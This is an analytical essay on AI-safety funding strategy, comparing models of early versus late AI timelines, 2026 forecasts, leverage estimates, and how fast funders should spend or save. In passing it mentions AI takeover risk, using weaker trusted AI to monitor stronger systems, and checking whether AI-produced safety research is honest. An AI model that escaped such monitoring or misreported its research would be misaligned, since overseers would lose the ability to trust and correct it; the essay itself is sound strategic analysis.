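He also concluded that work on AI-later is useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people should design it for that purpose. The models only weakly supported putting more effort into AI-soon. He thought better estimates of the inputs would be valuable, because few people had tried to estimate them and replacing one researcher's numbers with another's could reverse the result.

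These conclusions are more cautious than the summary on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, where the institute gave the report's "primary finding" as that people should, all else being equal, prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early. The report opens with the same point, but for AI all else is not equal, because most of the researchers thought the early scenario much less likely. The report doesn't claim that AI will probably come soon or that most safety work should assume it will.

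Cotton-Barratt then asked, without using a formula, whether people would naturally put too much or too little work into AI-soon. They might put in too much because they like problems that are close and concrete, or too little because they dislike looking foolish. If AI-soon has a 1% chance, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time, even if the decision was right. He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger, which agreed with the first model. He also thought a large, confident effort could discredit the field if AI did not arrive on time, but that people could guard against this. Neither model includes this harm, which would affect only AI-later.

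The choice many funders faced in 2015 was between direct research for AI-soon and recruitment for AI-later, and the report leaves this comparison open. Its formulas can be combined to make it. By the reasoning of the second model, growth work on L is worth p(L)/h(L), while direct work on S is worth p(S) × n(S)/r(S). The value of the direct work relative to the growth work is therefore

[p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] × n(S) × [h(S)/r(S)]

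The product of the first two terms is 0.66 with the median estimates. Neither of the other two can exceed 1, because work done now is no more relevant than work done at the last moment, and work done so far is no more than the final total. If present work is half as relevant as late work, and the final total for AI-soon is five times the present total, direct work for AI-soon is worth 0.066 times as much as growth work for AI-later.

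That is a fifteenfold advantage for recruitment, in line with Ord's advice, but it follows almost entirely from the assumption of unlimited exponential growth. The same assumption implies that growth work on AI-soon beats direct work on AI-soon right up to the deadline. *How valuable is movement growth?*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Project, starts from the observation that movement building can't always be better than direct work. It tracks people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it, which is a more plausible way to decide when recruiting should stop.

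The first model also gives a limit to the shift towards early work. Extra direct work is equally valuable in the two scenarios when r(S)/r(L) equals [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)], which is 0.33 with the median estimates. The researchers' median estimate of r(S)/r(L) for total work was 0.1. Funders should therefore have favoured AI-soon until the total work expected in that scenario was about 3.3 times as large, and then divided extra money more evenly. By 2026, Ord suspected that people working on AI risk might have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival, though he found it hard to know how they divided their work.

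## Whether short AI timelines offer more leverage

In 2015, the median estimate at FHI was that AI-soon (roughly human-level AI by 2035) was about a fifth as likely as AI-later. Forecasts have changed a lot since then. The table lists some published or quoted in 2026.

| Forecaster | When in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | Quoted in March | AI can do all remote work | Median 2045 |
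| Ord | March | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ryan Greenblatt | About March | AI does all AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Quoted in March | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
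| AI Futures Project | November | AI replaces human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The events in the table differ, but that doesn't explain the whole spread of forecasts. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil forecast the same event, AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and gave very different medians.

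The shortest timelines are also among the newest. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a well-known scenario called *AI 2027*, revises its estimates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update made only a slight change. Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI progress. In August, even the one with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance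 of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but that many people remained sceptical. The recent record is one reason to take the fast forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. This is good evidence about near-term progress but weaker evidence about transformative AI, which may depend on something the trends don't measure. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord said that much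 depends on whether AI research mostly needs incremental improvement or rare creative ideas that current models haven't yet shown they can produce.

Even Ord's forecast reverses the 2015 estimate, making the early period slightly more likely than the later one. He gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and linear interpolation between his figures puts about 40% of the probability before the end of 2035 and about 32% in the following 50 years. Kokotajlo's March figures put 63% before 2033. The old cutoff for AI-soon is also less useful than it was, because arrival in 2027 calls for very different plans from arrival in 2034, yet both count as AI-soon.

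### Two ways to improve the outcome

To compare timeline scenarios, a funder needs to know both how probable each one is and how much leverage it offers, meaning how far a unit of work changes the outcome if that scenario occurs. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note for Forethought from January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill questioned the common view that leverage is highest if AI comes very soon. The argument for that view is that fewer people will have worked on the problem in that case and the danger is greater. Taylor and MacAskill compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

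Let A be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and let V be the value of the future if people avoid one. V runs from 0, the value after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then A × V. If p is the probability of the scenario, work that raises A by a small amount a is worth

**p × a × V**

and work that raises V by a small amount b is worth

**p × A × b**

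The 2015 formula contained p and something like a, but it treated averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI came. Taylor and MacAskill's main contribution is V, which lets that value vary with when AI arrives.

Several considerations affect a. If AI comes late, governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice the danger, so one more project adds less, and there will probably be less risk left to remove. But the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and another eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. Under logarithmic returns, this growth matters less than it seems, because the community's effect depends on its share of all the work. If its resources grow fourfold while everyone's together grow tenfold, its effect falls to about 40% of what it would have been. If both grow at the same rate, its effect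 stays the same, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model.

The speed of takeoff matters as well as its date. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating AI research to far exceeding human abilities. Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI comes later. One reason is that whatever makes each improvement difficult would delay both the start of takeoff and its later stages. Another is that AI will probably automate software research first, while chip design and production improve more slowly. A slow takeoff gives institutions time to respond and makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

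Late arrival of advanced AI also has disadvantages. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, so those companies may well adopt their methods. The researchers would probably have less influence over a government project, and even less over a Chinese one. Present systems may also be unusually safe because they learn a great deal about human values from human text, which a later kind of AI might not do.

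### How good the future would be

To estimate V, Forethought assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one. To reach such a future, humanity would have to avoid four failures. The first is that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything. The second is a war or pandemic. The third is that too few people with power have values that would become good after reflection. The fourth is that people reflect badly, or fail to strike bargains with others who want different things. Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that humanity had avoided the earlier ones.

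| Chance of avoiding | Taylor, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Bad reflection or failed bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
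| Product (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. Both authors think the future would be best if AI came around 2035. They worry more about a fast takeoff that lets a few people seize power if AI comes in 2027, and more about China if it comes in 2045.

A reader asked why the United States should be expected to lose its lead, an assumption that considerably affects Taylor's estimates. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival in the 2027 scenario and a 50% chance in the 2045 one. She thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If the American and Chinese chances stayed at their 2027 levels, her estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration in the 2045 scenario would be 89% instead of 75%.

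Taylor and MacAskill disagree about V by a factor of about four or five, which cancels when comparing dates but matters when choosing between reducing takeover risk and improving the future. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising V by 0.01 is worth 0.008. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth 0.0027 by Taylor's figures and 0.0007 by MacAskill's. A low estimate of V therefore favours work on improving the future if such improvements are about as easy to make as cuts in risk, which nobody has shown.

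The authors acknowledged that their estimates are fragile, and wrote that making them on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario on top. The product is worth keeping in mind even for someone who ignores every number in the table.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1.4 percentage points if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, and by one point if this happens in 2035. The 2027 scenario offers 40% more leverage if only risk is counted. Multiplying by Taylor's estimates of V reduces that advantage to 7%. With MacAskill's estimates, the 2027 scenario offers 10% less leverage than the 2035 scenario. If the researcher also thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it offers more expected leverage under either author's estimates.

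Forethought recommends that different groups focus on different AI timelines. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should concentrate on early scenarios, because they may be able to reduce risk much more in the next few years. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People working to improve the future should tentatively focus on scenarios nearer 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in later scenarios and so benefit from their work. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in an early scenario and 90% in a late one, the same improvement in V is worth 29% more in the late one.

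These recommendations leave out p, which is a large omission given the November forecasts. If the 2027 scenario has a 55% chance and the 2035 scenario a 20% chance, the 2027 scenario is 2.75 times as likely. V is only 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in the 2035 scenario. Someone who believes the AI Futures forecast therefore has good reason to prepare mainly for 2027, even if leverage is no higher in that scenario.

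### When AI can do safety research

Both FHI papers assumed that people would do the work. If AI systems can do safety research before they become too powerful to control, a funder may be able to buy a lot of labour quickly. Hiring people is slow and good candidates are scarce, but a funder could run as many copies of a capable AI system as the budget allowed. Forethought expects the period when AI systems can do this research but are still controllable to be longer if takeoff is slow, which is another reason for funders to give more weight to later dates. The possibility of buying AI labour also affects whether funders should save money.

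In a hypothetical case, people have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by the time AI systems can take over the job, and money then buys another 10,000 researcher-years each month. The total reaches 20,000 if this period lasts one month and 250,000 if it lasts two years. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of human research today is worth 12.5 times as much if the period is the shorter one. This strengthens the case for aiming human research at early scenarios, and is consistent with Ord's 2014 point that later tools can make early work unnecessary.

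Research that must come first is an important exception. Nobody can safely hand the work to AI systems without a way to tell whether their results are honest and correct. If people haven't developed one in time, the 250,000 researcher-years may be worth very little. This is an example of serial depth, and the missing stage is easier to identify now than it would have been in 2014.

METR estimates that AI is already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI speeds up safety research equally, researchers will get as much done before AI reaches any given level of ability, but in fewer months. Legislatures and universities will not speed up nearly as much. If AI progress runs at twice its historical rate, a law that takes 18 months to pass will arrive after what would once have been 36 months of progress. How ready institutions are therefore depends on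 the pace of AI research as well as on when AI overtakes people.

### Planning for every date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that experts who have disagreed for this long can't all justify narrow forecasts, since each would have to assume that the others see things less clearly. He also pointed out that the best-known advocates of short timelines often give wide ranges themselves. In March, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

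A single date is therefore a poor basis for a plan. Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord also warned ministers against choosing whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since only crude responses may be left by then.

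This is a clear change from the sequence Ord recommended in 2014, which left most specialist research to later decades. He now wants the whole community to hold a portfolio in which some people prepare for AI arriving next year while others begin projects that need a decade. That is close to Cotton-Barratt's position in 2015, and Ord agrees with him that early scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone justifies. But he thinks people outside the field, especially governments, most need to hear this.

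Ord still worries about nearsightedness. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A plan built around the present American administration or today's leading companies could then be useless. Ord therefore recommends paying less attention to daily AI news and being more open to policies that are politically impossible now. He would also avoid statements that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

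His case for slow projects draws partly on experience. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he began *The Precipice*, he feared that AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter, but he was glad he had gone ahead. He chose both examples from his own successes, so they show that slow projects can succeed but not how often they do.

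In Ord's example, a new book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This assumes that work matters equally whenever AI arrives. If work counts three times as much in worlds where AI arrives within five years, those worlds get a weight of 0.6 and the rest get 0.8, so the book keeps 57% of its value. For someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of AI within five years, the book keeps 30% without the extra weight and about 12.5% with it. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. That seems reasonable on his forecast, but much too high on the AI Futures forecast.

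The same forecasters also give some support to his general approach. Kokotajlo's estimates drifted later after he chose 2027 for the scenario, then moved back towards that year during 2026. A community that reorganized after every update would keep abandoning and restarting its long projects.

### Concentrating on the next few years

One reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted most of his points but still concluded that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all AI research within five years, and thought such worlds were riskier and more neglected. People can also aim their work better when they probably already know the companies, techniques and politicians involved, and concrete problems are easier to think about. The commenter's main doubt was that work on improving the future after people have avoided a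 takeover might have more leverage on long timelines. Forethought reached a similar conclusion, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Ord also told Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

Trevor Levin tried to quantify the extra weight by taking Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI and multiplying them by guesses about leverage.

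| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin gives the example of someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If they go straight to work, they can influence decisions in the first three periods, which is worth 15 + 25 + 20, or 60 units. If they take the degree, they miss the first period, but their work in the next two is worth 1.4 × 45, or 63 units, so the degree is slightly better. After weighting for leverage, going straight to work is worth 87 units and the degree only 61.

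The multipliers are weak evidence. Levin adapted them from an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But in this example the degree is the worse choice as long as the early multiplier exceeds 1.2, so the conclusion would hold even if the figure of 3 were much too high. It would not apply to a degree that more than doubled someone's effectiveness, which would be the better choice even with Levin's weights.

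Neither Levin's table nor Forethought's formula includes work that changes the date. Another commenter on Ord's essay thought people were putting too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI, especially since a solution is less likely if AI comes soon. Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The product can be extended to value a delay. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2035 one, and the 2027 scenario is 50% likely. By Taylor's estimates of V, moving one percentage point of probability from 2027 to 2035 is worth about 70% as much as cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by one point. By MacAskill's, it is worth about 10% more than that cut. Delay can therefore be compared with research on the same terms, although these figures assume that a deliberate delay would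 bring the same benefits as AI turning out to be harder to build.

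## Spending now or saving: models for a funder

A philanthropist with £100 million for AI safety can buy research this year, pay for recruitment that brings in more people and money later, or leave the money invested. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 rule for a problem with one funder was to spend an extra pound now whenever its expected benefit over the next year exceeded a year's interest. The rule assumes that the funder will still have the money next year and that it will still be of some use. This is less reasonable if transformative AI may arrive before the funder has spent the money.

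### What goes into a discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a funder counts a later benefit for less than the same benefit today. Economists often include pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. A funder who rejects that still has other reasons to discount. A catastrophe could make the planned work pointless. A government could confiscate the money, or the people running the fund in 20 years could have different values from its founder. Opportunities could also get worse, for instance because other donors have taken the best ones. (If they are improving, the discount rate falls.)

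Suppose a funder puts the yearly chance of a relevant catastrophe at 0.3%, of losing the assets at 0.5% and of losing the founder's values at 1%, and expects opportunities to worsen by 0.2% a year. These add up to a discount rate of 2%. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard result about the share of capital that a lone spender should spend each year, which simplifies to

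**r + (δ − r)/γ**

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is the discount rate, and γ measures how quickly the returns to a single year's spending diminish. When γ is 1, each doubling of the year's spending adds the same benefit. The interest rate then cancels out, because a higher rate makes waiting more rewarding but also makes the funder richer later, when an extra pound will do less good. In this case, the funder should spend 2% of the capital each year.

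If money will be useless once advanced AI arrives, δ should also include the yearly chance of arrival. A 10% chance raises the discount rate in the example from 2% to 12%, which raises the best share to spend. The effect of γ depends on how patient the funder is. At 5% interest, lowering γ from 1 to 0.7 cuts the best share from 2% to 0.7% for a funder with a 2% discount rate, but raises it from 12% to 15% for a funder with a 12% rate.

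The formula values each year's spending separately, as if research funded in 2026 were useful only in that year. A safety method found this year may still be useful in five years, which is a reason to fund the research early.

### One funder and an uncertain date

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a five-part model of a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.) Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influencing how other people build AI, and saves the rest.

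1. Money grows at the interest rate and falls with spending.
2. A year's spending of x on research adds x^0.3 to the stock of research, which loses about 3% a year as it goes out of date.
3. A year's spending of x on influence adds x^0.2 to the stock of influence, adjusted for competition and for the influence the funder already has. Half of this stock disappears in 2.8 years.
4. The two stocks combine into a single number for preparedness, S. If AI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well is Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), an S-shaped curve whose steepness l and midpoint S₀ depend on how hard the problem is.
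5. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt, where p(t) is the probability density of AI arriving at time t and d is a discount rate of 2%.

The last expression is the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates, with later successes counting for less. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Spreading a sum evenly over two years produces 62% more research than spending it all in one, so a last-minute rush is very inefficient.

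The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 was 25%, 10% and 4%. Cook and Corlouer gave more than one figure for two of the hard cases. The last column uses the simple formula with γ = 1, a constant yearly chance of arrival that matches the median date, and the same 2% for everything else.

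| Median date for AI | Easy | Medium | Hard | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 11% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% | 6% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% | 4% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. The best schedule raised the objective by 1.6% to 39%, depending on the case, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. If the initial chance of success was 20%, a 15% improvement would add three percentage points.

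If the problem is harder, a funder should spend faster with a median of 2030 but slower with a median of 2040. This seems to come from the S-shaped curve relating preparedness to the chance of success. An extra unit of preparedness adds 6.5 times as much to that chance when it is 50% as when it is 4%. A funder far down the curve with plenty of time can save now and reach the steep part later. The curve would also explain why Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with a tenth of the money should save more of it, and one with ten times as much should spend a much larger share.

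Cotton-Barratt's models imply the opposite. In the box model, the first resources past the bottom of the range do the most good, so a field that has received little money is a good place to spend now. The two approaches differ on whether the earliest work on a hard problem is the most valuable or the least, and a funder has to decide which is right before using either. The box model seems to better describe a problem of unknown difficulty, while the S-curve suits a safeguard that needs several components before it works at all.

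### How the answer has aged

The dates in the table reflect opinion in 2022. The shortest case gave AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. By late 2026, the AI Futures Project thought that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, while Ord's median of 2038 is close to the middle row. A median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and is now four years away. More recent forecasts therefore favour faster spending, and someone who still expects AI around 2030 might well get a figure above 35%. But if success is almost impossible in the next few years and achievable later, the funder may do better to save in case AI arrives late, even with a 2030 median.

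Other inputs have moved in the opposite direction. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the community, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. They assumed that capital was growing by 20% a year because the total had been about $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the growth rate would have been about 6%. In the model, slower growth and a smaller starting fund both lower the best spending rate.

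Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate also looks high. It implies an 86% chance that, within a century, something other than AI will make the work irrelevant. They cited forecasters who put the chance of any global catastrophe this century at 18%, or about 0.25% a year. Part of the 2% could represent the chance that other people solve the problem first, but Cook and Corlouer admitted that this is a poor way to include outside research and called the treatment of such research their model's biggest weakness. Cotton-Barratt had avoided the difficulty by counting everyone's resources in his totals.

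A month after publication, Cook added a simulation that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. These rates are still above 3%, and they are probably a better guide than the range of 5% to 35% because they depend less on one set of guesses.

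In the post's second model, the funder draws on a stock of skills, trust and money to do work that soon loses its value. The best spending rate was at most about 3% a year for median dates of 2040 and 2050, and 5% to 10% for 2030. The argument for spending much faster therefore depends heavily on research keeping its value.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that lowering standards enough to spend at the higher rates would clearly be a terrible idea, and wondered which of the model's assumptions led to those rates. A reputation for extravagance might do harm, or the community might already have been funding every project that seemed worthwhile. The model assumes an endless supply of projects of gradually falling quality. If good projects had run out in 2022, the useful way to spend money was to increase the number of people able to start them.

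### Keeping money for the last months

A funder might want a reserve for the period just before advanced AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer included a "fire alarm" in their model, after which the funder knows that AI is near and spends part of the remaining capital. In the model, spending a tenth of the capital over six months raised the objective by 36%.

The economist Philip Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, found a mistake in this calculation: its result depends on the units of money. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If a user enters $100 million as 100, the same sum buys 3.2 times as much research per year before the alarm as after it. If the user enters it as 100,000,000, it buys 100 times as much. Trammell thought the mistakes in the model were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. Cook replied that the main results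 assumed no spending after an alarm, so this error didn't affect them. In a later forum comment, Cook wrote that he had not recalculated the alarm results, and guessed that money would probably be useless after AI arrives, which favours more aggressive giving.

That guess matters less than one might expect. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a similar model in which donors decide once a decade and value any money they have left when AI arrives. The donors still spent faster when timelines were shorter. In an earlier version, where leftover money had no value, they sometimes spent everything.

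The value of a reserve depends more on what it could buy. Cook and Corlouer expected a few insiders to do all the useful work after the alarm, so they used an exponent of 0.05, which means that doubling the research budget at that point produces only 3.5% more research. If AI systems can do safety research by then, a funder could buy far more. Suppose a pound will pay for ten times as much research in two years, and there is a 50% chance of being able to use it before AI becomes too powerful to control. Saving the pound then buys five times as much research in expectation as spending it now. This doesn't apply to research that has to come first, such as ways to check the AI systems' results.

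A deliberate pause would create such a period. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people who already exist, the best course under many assumptions is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom treats the date of AI as a choice, while Cook and Corlouer took it as given. He is not advising funders, but a donor who expected such a pause would have a stronger reason to save some money. A donor who relied on the pause would lose heavily if it never happened.

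### When other funders respond

Trammell's broader objection was that the 2022 model has only one funder. He thought it was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. He didn't know whether assuming a single funder was close enough to reality for AI safety. Cook accepted the point. He had begun the project with a narrower field in mind, preventing vast suffering caused by AI, which had more or less one large funder. He still thought a shared goal made the community behave enough like a single funder.

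Cotton-Barratt also assumed that other funders ignore what a donor does. Trammell dropped that assumption in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), and his 2024 paper analyzes the game between two funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. Donors do appear to differ in this way. In a survey of effective altruism donors that he cites, 44% of 377 respondents reported no pure time preference, and 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year.

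In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one invests, then the patient one takes over when the impatient funder's money runs out. The patient funder has no reason to add to spending it already considers too high. The impatient funder spends faster than it would alone because it knows the patient one will pay later.

Funders who agree about the value of the future can still play this game if they disagree about when AI will arrive. Suppose two funders each have £100 million, the interest rate is 5%, and both discount by 1% a year for reasons other than AI. One thinks AI has a 15% chance of arriving each year and the other thinks 4%, so their discount rates are 16% and 5%. With γ = 1, Trammell's formulas give the following results.

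| | If each were the only funder | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| First-year rate, short timelines | £16m | £26m |
| First-year rate, long timelines | £5m | Nothing |
| Short-timelines money runs out | Never | After 6 years |

At the handover, total spending drops from about £13 million a year to £7 million. Both funders would prefer a smoother path. The patient funder also risks having spent nothing by the time AI arrives. It estimates a 21% chance that AI will arrive during those six years, while the other funder estimates 59%.

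The two funders can do better by cooperating. Trammell proves that any division of spending over time that both prefer to this outcome can also be stable, provided they can watch each other and return to the uncooperative pattern if one of them cheats. A few large funders who know each other could probably manage this. The formulas treat each year's spending separately, so they leave out the value of research that builds on earlier research. If a safeguard needs a long sequence of work, a patient funder who waits for others to finish spending may start too late.

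Trammell uses the game to argue that laws requiring foundations to pay out a minimum share each year can be very costly to patient donors. American foundations must pay out at least 5%. Suppose the discount rates are 5% and 1%, and the patient funder holds a tenth of the money. By his formulas, that funder would wait 61 years before spending anything and give up more than 99.9% of its money to avoid a 5% minimum.

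The algebra is right, but the funder would accept that bargain only because the tiny remainder could grow for more than 300 years. A 1% discount rate seems too low for a plan that long, since few funds keep their assets and their founders' values for three centuries. The result also has little bearing on AI safety for anyone who expects AI within a few decades, because even a patient funder would discount much more heavily given the chance of its arrival.

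### What a whole society should pay

Governments can raise far more money than philanthropists, and they usually justify spending on safety by the value of living people's lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies that method to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it avoids disputes about how long humanity will last.

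In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that comes at the end of a period of ten years. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers:

- the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending;
- the risk itself;
- the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

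Cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give 1.8%. These correspond roughly to the tractability and scale of Cotton-Barratt's formula.

For the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. The best share is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Giving some weight to future people raises it to 29.5%. Jones ran ten million simulations with uncertain inputs, in which the best share averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing.

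These figures appear much too high on the paper's own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending a full year's output lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. After Jones's adjustments for the ten-year wait, a life is worth about 122 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth 0.3 years of consumption per person but costs a full year's. The spending comes out ahead because the equation includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

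If the cost covers all ten years, the best policy in the baseline case is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of two median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best rate of spending is about 8% of output a year. If the risk stays at 1% but his allowance for future people is included, the best rate is about 5%. With this correction, the argument for large public spending therefore requires either a higher estimate of the risk or some concern for future generations.

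The answer also depends on how much risk the first spending removes. Jones assumes that every extra year's worth of output removes half of the remaining removable risk, so small sums achieve little. Logarithmic returns would make the first spending much more productive. Suppose each doubling of total spending lowered the risk by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth 0.024 years of consumption to each person. By the reasoning behind Cotton-Barratt's single-funder rule, society should then spend a total of 3.5% of one year's output, or 0.35% a year for ten years. This holds even if the risk is 1% and people care only about themselves.

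## Whether these models shaped funders' spending on AI safety

Funders have paid for work on AI safety since at least 2015, and much of their spending resembles the priorities the FHI models imply. This is weak evidence that the models influenced them, because a funder who had never heard of the models might have made the same choices. For example, suppose a funder who used the models would certainly have made AI a priority, and one who didn't would have had a 70% chance of doing so. If there was initially a 50% chance that a particular funder used the models, learning that it made AI a priority would raise that chance only to 59%.

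Better evidence would be a funder naming a model as its reason for a decision it had not already made, or making a choice that few people would make without the model, such as spending the exact share of capital that a formula gives. A change in the pace of spending soon after a model appeared would also count, if nothing else could explain it. Even without any of this evidence, a model could still have had some influence through conversations that nobody wrote down.

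80,000 Hours comes closest to passing the first test, because it credited Cotton-Barratt when it adopted numerical scores for problems. However, it already had a framework for choosing a cause, and it advises people on careers instead of making large grants. The formula clearly changed how the charity scored problems, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed which problems ranked highest or where any donor's money went.

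### How Open Philanthropy chooses causes

The most important case is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It began as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in 2017 and recommends grants for Good Ventures to fund.

Coefficient Giving's basic method is to equalize marginal returns, moving money between areas until the last dollar does about as much good in each. This requires a common unit, which *Cost-Effectiveness* defines as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A 1% rise in income counts the same for everyone, so $1 for someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000 units. A grant should normally produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, which is a year of healthy life for every $50.

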